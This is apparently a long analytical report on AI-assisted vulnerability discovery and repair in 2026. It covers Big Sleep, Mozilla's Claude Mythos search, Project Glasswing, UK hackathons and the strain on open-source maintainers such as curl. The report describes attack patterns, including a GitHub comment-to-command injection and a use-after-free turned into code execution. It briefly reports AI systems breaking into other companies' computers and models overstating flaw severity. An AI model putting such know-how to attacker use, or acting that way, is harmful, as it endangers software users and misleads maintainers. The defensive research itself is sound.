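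A company could have its own staff and an outside team search for flaws separately, then compare their lists. If the staff found 40 flaws, the outsiders found 30, and 12 were on both lists, the outsiders would have added 18. The company could also use the overlap to roughly estimate the total number of flaws. The outsiders found 12 of the staff's 40 flaws, or 30%. If the 30 flaws they found were also 30% of the total, there would be about 100 flaws, with about 42 still undiscovered. Some flaws are easier for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and makes this estimate too low.

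The two teams testing an AI system would first have to agree on when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw. They would also need equal access to the system.

### The agreements in late 2026

In June 2026, the US government reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers, the government finalised voluntary tests for advanced models. These tests measure how well a model can hack (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*), whereas the 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent tested how well a product could resist hackers.

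The White House did not publish the testing framework. It later refused to give key documents about it to a non-profit organisation that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements require companies to fix anything.

Cooperation with Britain also faltered. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had already declined to submit a model once that month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The administration reportedly dropped the request in October. The Straits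 Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says companies could share models again but does not say whether they had.

By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that politicians might change or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre.

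The government has since turned to private testers as well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would create a permanent testing system. Two would rely on independent organisations, and the third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government testers inside the companies. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

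## Partnerships that searched the owner's own code

A company that searches its own software has programmers who know the code. They can usually tell whether a finding is real, and they can fix the flaw themselves instead of reporting it to someone outside the company and waiting. Such programmes should therefore fix a larger share of the flaws they find than programmes that send reports to volunteers.

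### Big Sleep, from SQLite to Chrome

Big Sleep began in about mid-2023 as Project Naptime at Google's Project Zero, whose security researchers look for flaws that software makers don't know about. Security Boulevard's *Google's Project Naptime Aims for AI-Based Vulnerability Research* (2024) explains that the team wanted a language model to work as its researchers did, by guessing where a program might break, testing the guess and revising it. The project became Big Sleep when Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, joined it.

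In 2024 the team tried the agent on SQLite, the database program in which Team Atlanta had recently found a bug. Attackers often exploit flaws closely related to ones that developers have already patched, and the researchers thought that looking for these would suit a language model better than an open-ended search. So they collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand and gave the agent the rest. For each change, the agent had to look for related flaws that SQLite's developers might have missed.

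Google Project Zero (2024) describes one successful run. The agent read a change to SQLite's code, guessed where the new code might go wrong and ran a test. The test failed because the agent's copy of SQLite lacked a component, so the agent switched to another component, wrote a new query and crashed the program. SQLite uses −1 as a code for a row's identifier, but one function treated it as an ordinary column number and could write data outside the correct block of memory. This wasn't quite the flaw the agent had been looking for, but after the crash the agent explained the cause accurately. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

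The researchers then tried fuzzing, but it didn't find the same flaw in 150 hours of processor time. They still thought a fuzzer built for a particular program would probably find at least as many flaws as Big Sleep. They listed the project's 16 contributors alphabetically, without roles, so the public record doesn't show how the security researchers and AI researchers divided the work, though it does show how people and the agent did.

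In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Google's threat intelligence staff, who track attackers, had used Big Sleep to find another SQLite flaw just before attackers could exploit it. Google refused to give details, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so outsiders can't judge how much Big Sleep contributed. The next month, Google announced 20 more flaws that Big Sleep had found and reproduced. A human expert had checked each one before Google reported it (Çelebi, 2025, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*).

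The partnership also searched Google's own browser, Chrome, in addition to SQLite, which belongs to other developers. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's graphics code and in the part that runs JavaScript. In early 2026 the Chrome team built a wider search system around Google's Gemini model, and the system found a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. The team gave the system a record of Chrome's past flaws and code changes. The team also encouraged developers to write down which parts of the program should trust which, and a second agent uses these notes to criticise the first agent's findings.

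For most flaws, other agents propose several fixes, choose the best and write tests for it. A developer then reviews the result. The Chrome team fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. But this total includes bugs from every source, and by March 2026 the team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Google doesn't give separate figures for bugs that outsiders reported and bugs that its own agents found.

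Big Sleep's contribution is easier to see in new code. Big Sleep and a related tool, CodeMender, check changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May 2026, they stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users. Catching a flaw at this stage is especially useful because nobody has to install a patch.

Older flaws in Chrome remain dangerous until users install the fix, and attackers can study that fix in the browser's public source code. Google needs one or two days to triage an urgent flaw and write, test and release a fix, but many users then wait much longer to restart the browser. The company is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to update most of Chrome without a restart.

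### Anthropic and Mozilla

In early 2026, Mozilla and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Mozilla's Firefox browser for security flaws, which led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148. They then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Firefox 150, released that April, included fixes for 271 flaws found in the second search, according to a Mozilla announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026).

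Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to daily.dev's *Behind the scenes hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Two of the flaws that Mozilla made public were 15 and 20 years old. Several let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would have had to combine these with other flaws to take over Firefox completely.

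Mozilla's engineers started with small experiments, using Opus 4.6 to look only for sandbox escapes. They then built a larger system on top of their existing fuzzing system. It ran many searches at once on temporary virtual machines, with each search aimed at a particular part of the code. The engineers chose the targets, removed duplicates, triaged the findings and managed the release of every fix. According to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*, they called the system "inherently project-specific" because it depended on Firefox's code, tools and procedures.

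Mozilla's engineers had earlier searched code with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they got too many false alarms to use the method widely. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the "asymmetric cost" of false reports, which take seconds to generate and much longer to disprove. The newer system let the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, and discarded any flaw that the test did not confirm.

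Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, called the system "extremely reliable at filtering out false positives" as long as engineers clearly defined what counted as success (Help Net Security, *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*). Memory errors are especially easy to confirm because existing tools can detect them automatically. But if a website shows one customer another customer's invoice, nothing crashes, so the test has to include a rule about who may see what.

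The number of flaws rose roughly twelvefold, from 22 to 271, but Mozilla and Anthropic were partners during both searches, so the partnership alone cannot explain the increase. AppSec Adventures' *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better ways of directing them. The figure of 271 includes only flaws that Mozilla fixed, so readers can't use it to calculate what share of the model's findings led to a repair.

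Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox that April, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. That leaves 152 that did not come from the Mythos search.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It feared that its Mythos Preview model would help attackers as much as defenders, so it withheld it from the public and offered it to organisations that maintain important software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described the programme at launch as limited to a few major technology companies. By 22 May, Anthropic said it had about 50 partners, including some banks, and planned to add more with help from the American and allied governments.

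Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Members searched mainly their own systems, while Anthropic separately scanned open-source projects. Anthropic withheld most details of its partners' findings until users had installed the patches. This protects users, but outsiders must rely on totals and a few examples the company chose.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and more than 10,000 between them. Its opening paragraph includes Anthropic's own findings in that total, so the partners' share is unclear. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its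 staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The company usually finds five to ten a month. Because it used both developers' models, its membership of Glasswing cannot fully explain the result.

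The published results say much more about finding flaws than about fixing them:

| Organisation | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 271 in the Mythos search, counting only those it fixed | 271 |
| Chrome | No separate figure for AI | 1,072 from all sources, in two versions |
| Glasswing partners | Over 10,000 high or critical | No total |
| Cloudflare | 2,000, including 400 high or critical | No total |
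| Palo Alto Networks | 75 | No total, but one release had over five times the usual number of patches |
| British government | 407 | All critical ones; no total |

Anthropic has some evidence that owners repair flaws quickly. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, a tool based on the publicly available Opus 4.7. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference, probably rightly, to companies fixing their own code. But it doesn't say how many flaws the companies found, so the two repair rates can't be compared. The customers could have patched the easy flaws and left many harder ones.

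### The British government's exercises

In Britain, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, held weekly hackathons for a month. Staff from nine government organisations searched their own public code, working with cybersecurity and AI specialists from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute.

The organisers gave the teams access to the models and let them design their own methods. One team sent each project through six AI agents in turn, each checking the previous agent's work, and a person then verified every important finding. Another ran ordinary scanning programs first, then had a model investigate the results and look for ways to combine several weaknesses into one attack. A third wrote its method down as instructions that other staff could reuse. Every week the organisers noted what had worked and built on it.

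One of the most serious flaws the teams found was in an automated process on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. When someone commented on a proposed change to the project, the process copied text from the comment into a command and ran it. GitHub's usual protection against unknown contributors applied to proposed changes but not to comments on them. A stranger could therefore have used a comment to run their own code on the machine running the process, and perhaps stolen the keys that the project used to approve changes.

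The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each. This excludes the specialists' time, which probably cost much more. Some findings were already known, and other protections prevented attackers from exploiting some of them.

The number of repairs is less clear. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) says the government "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities". The centre's own account says only that departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and patched the critical and high-risk ones they judged exploitable, and it doesn't give a number. A low repair rate would not necessarily be a failure, because leaving a harmless finding alone can be a sensible use of time.

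The AI Security Institute also searched its own cloud platform for unsafe settings, in a two-week exercise that brought together engineering and security staff (AISI, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*). His estimate suggests a large time saving, but it does not come from a timed comparison.

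Relying on foreign models has risks too. In June 2026 the US government barred non-American users from Anthropic's most powerful models, and Muncaster reported that the effect on the hackathons was unclear.

The coordination centre planned a second phase with more departments and private code. If it let departments join in random order, it could compare those that had joined with those still waiting. It could also give some waiting departments the models without the visiting specialists, which would help separate the value of the partnership from the value of the tools.

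### Evidence from outside the partnerships

Most of these organisations reported their own results, and many had an interest in looking careful or in selling AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, a working attack that uses a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This is good evidence that the model was better at exploiting flaws, but the benchmarks don't measure how well it finds them.

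Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 organisations that had used the model. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The jump coincided with both the model's release and a surge in spending. Divided equally among 50 partners, Glasswing's $100 million in credits would come to $2 million each. A company that spent $2 million on searches with an older model might also have found many more flaws than usual.

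The count has no comparison group either, since all 21 organisations had used Mythos Preview. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. In the first three months of 2026, before Glasswing began, CVE submissions to a US government database were already a third higher than a year earlier, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

Epoch AI mentions two reasons to think that older models might have done nearly as well. First, a start-up called AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is fairly weak evidence, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program. Second, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a file-transfer tool whose developers had reportedly already searched it with several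 AI tools.

Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and may have had few flaws left to find. Mozilla found hundreds in Firefox, which had also been heavily tested. Curl likely had fewer because it has far less code and its developers had already searched it with good AI tools.

Epoch AI concluded that it was uncertain whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the model's main practical benefits were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These could still lead to more repairs, because staff would spend less time on reports that don't matter.

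Google's September 2026 analysis covers the wider industry. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared published flaws that AI had probably found with all the others. Half of the AI-found flaws would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine from a distance, compared with 26% of the rest, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. The analysts also rated the risk of each flaw:

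| Google's risk rating | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Higher (the remainder) | About 3% | About 3% |

The AI-found flaws were much less likely to be minor, but no more likely to be among the worst. Google thinks much of the difference arises because researchers usually point their agents at important systems instead of scanning everything. A security specialist's choice of target could therefore account for part of what looks like the AI's skill. Google also warns that public records miss many AI-found flaws.

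Attackers also exploited more flaws during the same period. They used 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig. Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. Google suspects that attackers are using AI to study patches and work out how to exploit the flaws those patches fix. In February, for example, attackers began using a flaw that an AI agent had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of the flaw's publication.

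The partnerships did not necessarily fail, since attacks might have risen faster without them. But these figures show that the number of flaws a company fixes is a poor measure of its customers' safety. Chrome can update itself on most people's computers, but a company that sells remote-access software often has to wait for each customer to install the patch.

### What security specialists added

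Several companies told Axios that the models worked best alongside experienced security researchers. Most sell security products or expertise, which gives them a reason to say this, but they also described the specialists' work in enough detail to show where a model alone would have struggled.

Specialists often improved the search by telling the model about the system. At Palo Alto Networks, about 30% of the reported flaws were false at first, but the rate fell as staff taught the model about the environment it was searching. The written notes on trust in Chrome serve a similar purpose. A model may read code correctly and still report a harmless feature as a flaw if it has no information about who is supposed to have access.

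They also designed ways to check the results. Cisco warned in its published design for such systems that a model's confident claims are wrong often enough to make "unreviewed output worthless". Its researchers found that making a model state each claim in a checkable form, and then checking it, helped more than telling the model to be more careful. XBOW, a company that sells AI penetration testing, found Mythos Preview better at reading source code than at confirming that an attack would work. The model also sometimes exaggerated how much a flaw mattered in practice.

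The British teams similarly concluded that, with a well-designed process, many of the leading models scanned code about equally well, and that the best findings still depended heavily on people who could divide up the problem and understand the wider system. Mozilla's jump from 22 flaws to 271 suggests that the model can matter more than this. Firefox may have been a harder target, where most of the flaws a weaker model could find were already gone.

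It is harder to say what AI researchers added in person, beyond building the models. DeepMind's researchers helped build Big Sleep, and the AI Security Institute's specialists took part in the British hackathons, but neither programme published a comparison of its results with those of security staff who had only the model. Mozilla's engineers themselves did much of the work of adapting Claude to Firefox.

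Companies can now get some of the partners' expertise without joining a partnership. Anthropic offers qualifying customers the instructions and search tools it developed with its partners, including a program that maps a company's code and suggests what an attacker would target. Cisco has released its design for anyone to use. A company with good security staff might get much of the benefit of a partnership from these tools, but less experienced staff would still have to judge which findings were real.

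Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, told Axios that attackers would need less time to learn to use the new models well. Attackers already know how to exploit software, and that knowledge was much of what the companies' specialists had to supply.

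## What happened when AI-found flaws were sent to open-source maintainers

While the members of Project Glasswing searched their own systems for flaws, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It then had to convince each project's maintainers that the flaws were real and wait for them to find time for the repairs.

### The first 75 patches

By 22 May 2026, the model had produced 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Anthropic published figures for how far these serious ones had got:

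| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Of the 1,752 checked findings, 165 were false. Nobody had yet checked the other 4,450. Anthropic calculated that if the unchecked findings were real and serious at the same rate as the checked ones, the model had already found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws (62.4% of all 6,202 findings). That estimate would be too high if the most convincing findings were checked first.

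The last two rows do not follow directly from the ones above. The 530 reports appear to include 175 that Anthropic sent without a human check, relying on the model's own severity rating. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average can include only patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 reported flaws had not been patched.

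### What the security firms did

Anthropic had six outside security firms check the findings. A firm first reproduces the failure and rates its severity again. If the flaw is real, the firm looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. In the May figures, these checks removed 165 false findings and moved 493 real ones out of the serious categories.

The firms saved maintainers a lot of reading but could not decide whether a flaw mattered to the project. For example, a firm can show that an input crashes a program, but the maintainers may reply that no attacker could supply that input. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the published true-positive rate includes such "won't fix" findings and flaws that somebody had already reported.

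Most reports also bypassed the firms. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had told maintainers of 281 projects about 1,596 flaws of every severity, and they had patched 97. Anthropic sent 1,129 of the 1,596 (71%) straight to maintainers who had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic's published true-positive rate of 90.8% therefore did not measure the quality of most reports that maintainers received.

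### The count in November

Anthropic (2026) updated these totals on 2 November. They now cover its other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview:

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after a check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without a check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
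| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May. But the share of reports they had answered fell from 91% to 71%, as one would expect if reports were arriving faster than maintainers could read them.

The table shows a second bottleneck just after human checking, which Anthropic calls the "rate limiting step". The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers as checked reports. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known. Anthropic attributes the rest to limited capacity, and it also considers how many reports a project already has before contacting it. Hiring more checkers alone would not have produced many more patches.

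### How VulnCheck arrived at 217 repairs

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security vendor VulnCheck, used the same update to argue that the project was failing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) sets 37,966 findings against 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a review on the German site KIberblick, found that Garrity had copied the numbers correctly but had misread some of them. They count quite different things:

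| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw the models produced, before any check |
| 7,349 | Entries in Anthropic's public ledger, including duplicates and withdrawn findings |
| 5,087 | Findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers |
| 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix |
| 217 | Ledger entries marked "fixed" |
| 442 | CVE records that Garrity attributes to Anthropic |

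Dividing 629 patches by 5,087 reports gives a rate of 12%. This is a fairer measure of what happened after a report arrived than the 0.6% repair rate, which divides 217 by 37,966 findings, including about 33,000 that maintainers had never received.

Anthropic's two totals for repairs are harder to explain. The ledger entries marked as reported or fixed add up to 5,083, close to the dashboard's 5,087, so the two records seem to cover the same reports. Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after a patch, so the ledger may lag behind the dashboard. Garrity noted the mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), which gives the September totals as 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws between September and November, so repairs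 had not stalled.

Garrity's own list supports the same conclusion, since it has 442 CVE records, twice the number of fixes he counts. He adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442, and he doubts that the flaws were very dangerous. But a dangerous flaw also goes unexploited if users install the fix before attackers learn to use it, so the low number doesn't show how dangerous the flaws were.

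The ledger also contains more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic defines a ledger duplicate as a second record of a flaw it had already found itself, but Garrity took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held back its reports. When Anthropic removed the duplicates in November, its total of reported flaws fell, which means that it had sent some maintainers the same flaw more than once.

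Delay has also wasted some work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. In June, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that the start-up AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic expected people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses his complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full text of the report. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A match shows that the report was written before the hash was published, but it doesn't show that the flaw was important.

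VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs his own small AI search service, so neither is disinterested. Poireault (2026) asked Anthropic about Garrity's criticisms for *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* but had received no reply by publication.

### Anthropic's reasons for the low number

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few flaws. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy allows before publication. Anthropic was also probably missing some patches, because maintainers do not always announce security fixes and it then has to use Claude to search for them. Finally, it acknowledged that its reports were adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do.

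The first reason was fair in May but had weakened by November. A 90-day period for every flaw reported by 22 May would have ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches in the November total were for those 1,596 early reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Duplicates make 1,596 somewhat too high, but the share fixed would still be low unless a great many of the early reports were duplicates.

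The undercount is harder to assess because a maintainer might fix a flaw while tidying up nearby code, without anyone outside the project knowing. But the repair rate would reach 50% only if there were about three uncounted patches for every known one.

Other programmes have done better on a smaller scale. By February 2026, maintainers had fixed 58% of the flaws reported by FuzzingBrain, an AI Cyber Challenge finalist. Cornelißen says maintainers fixed 80% of the 120 flaws his own service reported to 15 projects. He credits the difference to checking every finding before a maintainer sees it. The number of reports per project does not explain the gap, since his service averaged eight and Anthropic between seven and eight. But he published no breakdown by severity, and Anthropic may have approached projects that were already much busier.

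### Disagreements about severity

Claude and the maintainers often disagreed about how serious a flaw was. In September, Garrity compared their ratings wherever the ledger contained both. Claude had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, and the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The comparison covers only flaws that maintainers had rated, so the gap across all the findings could be larger or smaller.

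The security firms also lowered many of the model's ratings, though less sharply. They agreed that 62.4% of the findings the model had put in the top two categories were real and serious.

Severity depends partly on facts that may not be in the code, such as whether a program reads files from strangers or only its developers' test data. Garrity suggests instructions written by an expert in rating severity might have given better results.

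A wrong rating wastes maintainers' time even when the flaw is real. They may drop other work for something that could have waited, and if nearly every report is rated high, they can't use the ratings to decide which to read first.

### The load on curl

In September 2025, curl's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer. The team took anywhere from a few hours to several days to assess each report. During one bad stretch in October 2026, about ten reports arrived every day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is roughly 20 times the earlier rate.

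Only some of the reports came from Anthropic. In May, Stenberg had written that Mythos found a single minor flaw in curl, and AISLE (2026) says that his post prompted many others to look for flaws, after which a large number of reports arrived. AISLE was one of those searching and sells a rival product, but its account suggests that publicity for one partnership can prompt many outsiders to search too.

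On 26 October 2026, curl stopped keeping reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities secret. People now post them on its public GitHub page, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg's reasons, given in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), were that the main maintainers were exhausted and that the team could quickly judge more than 90% of reports to be below high severity. He also hoped that outsiders would help assess the reports and check the fixes.

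Fixes needed checking because every announcement drew more people looking for flaws. When curl published a set of flaws with their fixes, people immediately used AI tools to look for similar mistakes in nearby code or gaps in the fixes. Outsiders might catch those gaps sooner if they examined a fix before its release.

Stenberg admitted that this policy gives attackers more time to study minor flaws, but he thought the extra risk was unavoidable. He had considered ignoring low-severity flaws altogether, but if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real flaw, the finder can appeal and another body may issue one.

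### Pauses in security work

Some projects took a break. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects such as Node.js and Express, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, following the example of curl's summer break. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in JavaScript projects, and that the foundation wanted to show them that taking a break is acceptable.

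Volunteers kept watching for emergencies during the break, and none came. The foundation published no CVE records in those three weeks, yet its 34 records in September were a monthly high. By late October 2026 it had published 146 that year, compared with three in all of 2025.

Only slightly fewer reports than usual arrived during the pause, so most of that work was waiting when the volunteers returned. The foundation expects to take another break around the end of the year.

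### Unchecked reports for projects that opt in

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unchecked reports of suspected flaws to open-source projects that want them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). It offered the service because people had been able to review only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 suspected flaws it had found. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the terms.

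A core maintainer applies for a scan and supplies instructions for building the software. Claude models scan the code, other agents check the findings, and the project receives the results by email. Each report includes a way to reproduce the failure and, where possible, the change that introduced it and a suggested patch. According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), maintainers can also tell Anthropic which inputs an attacker could control and how they rate severity. This gives the models some of the project knowledge they lacked before.

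No deadline applies to an unchecked report. If Anthropic later confirms the flaw through its usual process, a 90-day period can begin when it tells the maintainers about the confirmation. The rule protects volunteers from having to rush through many unconfirmed reports, but Cornelißen points out that it also leaves nobody responsible for a real flaw that gets overlooked among them.

Early evidence suggested that the reports were good. Penetration testers examined 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. They judged that 85 were fit to report, 11 were real but duplicated other reports, and one was wrong. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who said that the reports were as good as those written by people and sometimes better, particularly when they included a working attack. But the testers normally check reports for Anthropic,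 and they looked only at the top two severity levels.

Curl joined at the end of October, and on 5 November it received 45 reports of security flaws at once. Garrity and Poireault both used an interim count in which curl had rejected 19 of 34. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, later gave the result for all 45:

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
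| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only five (11%) described a security flaw. Similarly, a developer of the cryptography library wolfSSL said that all but two of 74 reports were valid, though only five became CVEs. Anthropic's true-positive rate of more than 90% and a maintainer's complaint that nine in ten reports were not security flaws can therefore both be accurate.

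Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but that far too many of them labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Of these reports, 80% turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of curl's other security reports in 2026. Some of the difference is because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw.

The team worked quickly, and by 18 November only 11 of the reported bugs still needed attention. But Stenberg wrote that the reports were too long and that, although a few suggested patches were almost exactly right, people more often had to work out the fix themselves. Nobody had yet analysed the 23 further bugs that Anthropic had sent as ordinary ones. He said that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

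Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the scanner as a service for projects that can keep up with confirmed high and critical reports and want to go further, so it is not intended for projects that are already struggling. Cornelißen objects that this helps the projects that need it least. A library that two people maintain in the evenings must still wait for Anthropic or one of its firms to check a finding. That is a drawback, but sending those two people 45 unchecked reports would probably be worse.

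### Two urgent repairs in October

Maintainers can move fast when a flaw is bad enough. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would ship its next release a few weeks early because of a single report. He mentioned in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* that Anthropic had found the flaw, and the discovery was his reason for joining the scanner.

When curl handled several transfers over one connection, it could keep using a piece of memory after freeing it. If an attacker controls what that memory holds next, curl may run the attacker's code. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg called the report "awesome" and recommended its ready-made copy of the whole set-up, which lets anyone reproduce the attack. Curl released the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious flaws. The flaw was only the third since 2021 that curl had rated as high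 severity.

PHP's developers had less control over events. On 21 October, they released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let a stranger run code on a website's server without logging in. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Three parties had reported the same flaw within six weeks, and word of it leaked early.

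An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, and their owners had to install the fixes before attackers worked out how to use the flaws. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had left unprotected, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of widespread damage.

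The same people were often dealing with several emergencies at once. Gascón describes how, in the week of the PHP fixes, Node.js and the code-hosting service GitLab also released urgent patches, and software makers had to stop trusting a company that issues security certificates for websites. That week, Stenberg was sorting through curl's own reports and also had to update PHP on his blog. When a project releases a patch faster, its users do not get more time to install it.

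### What a repair requires

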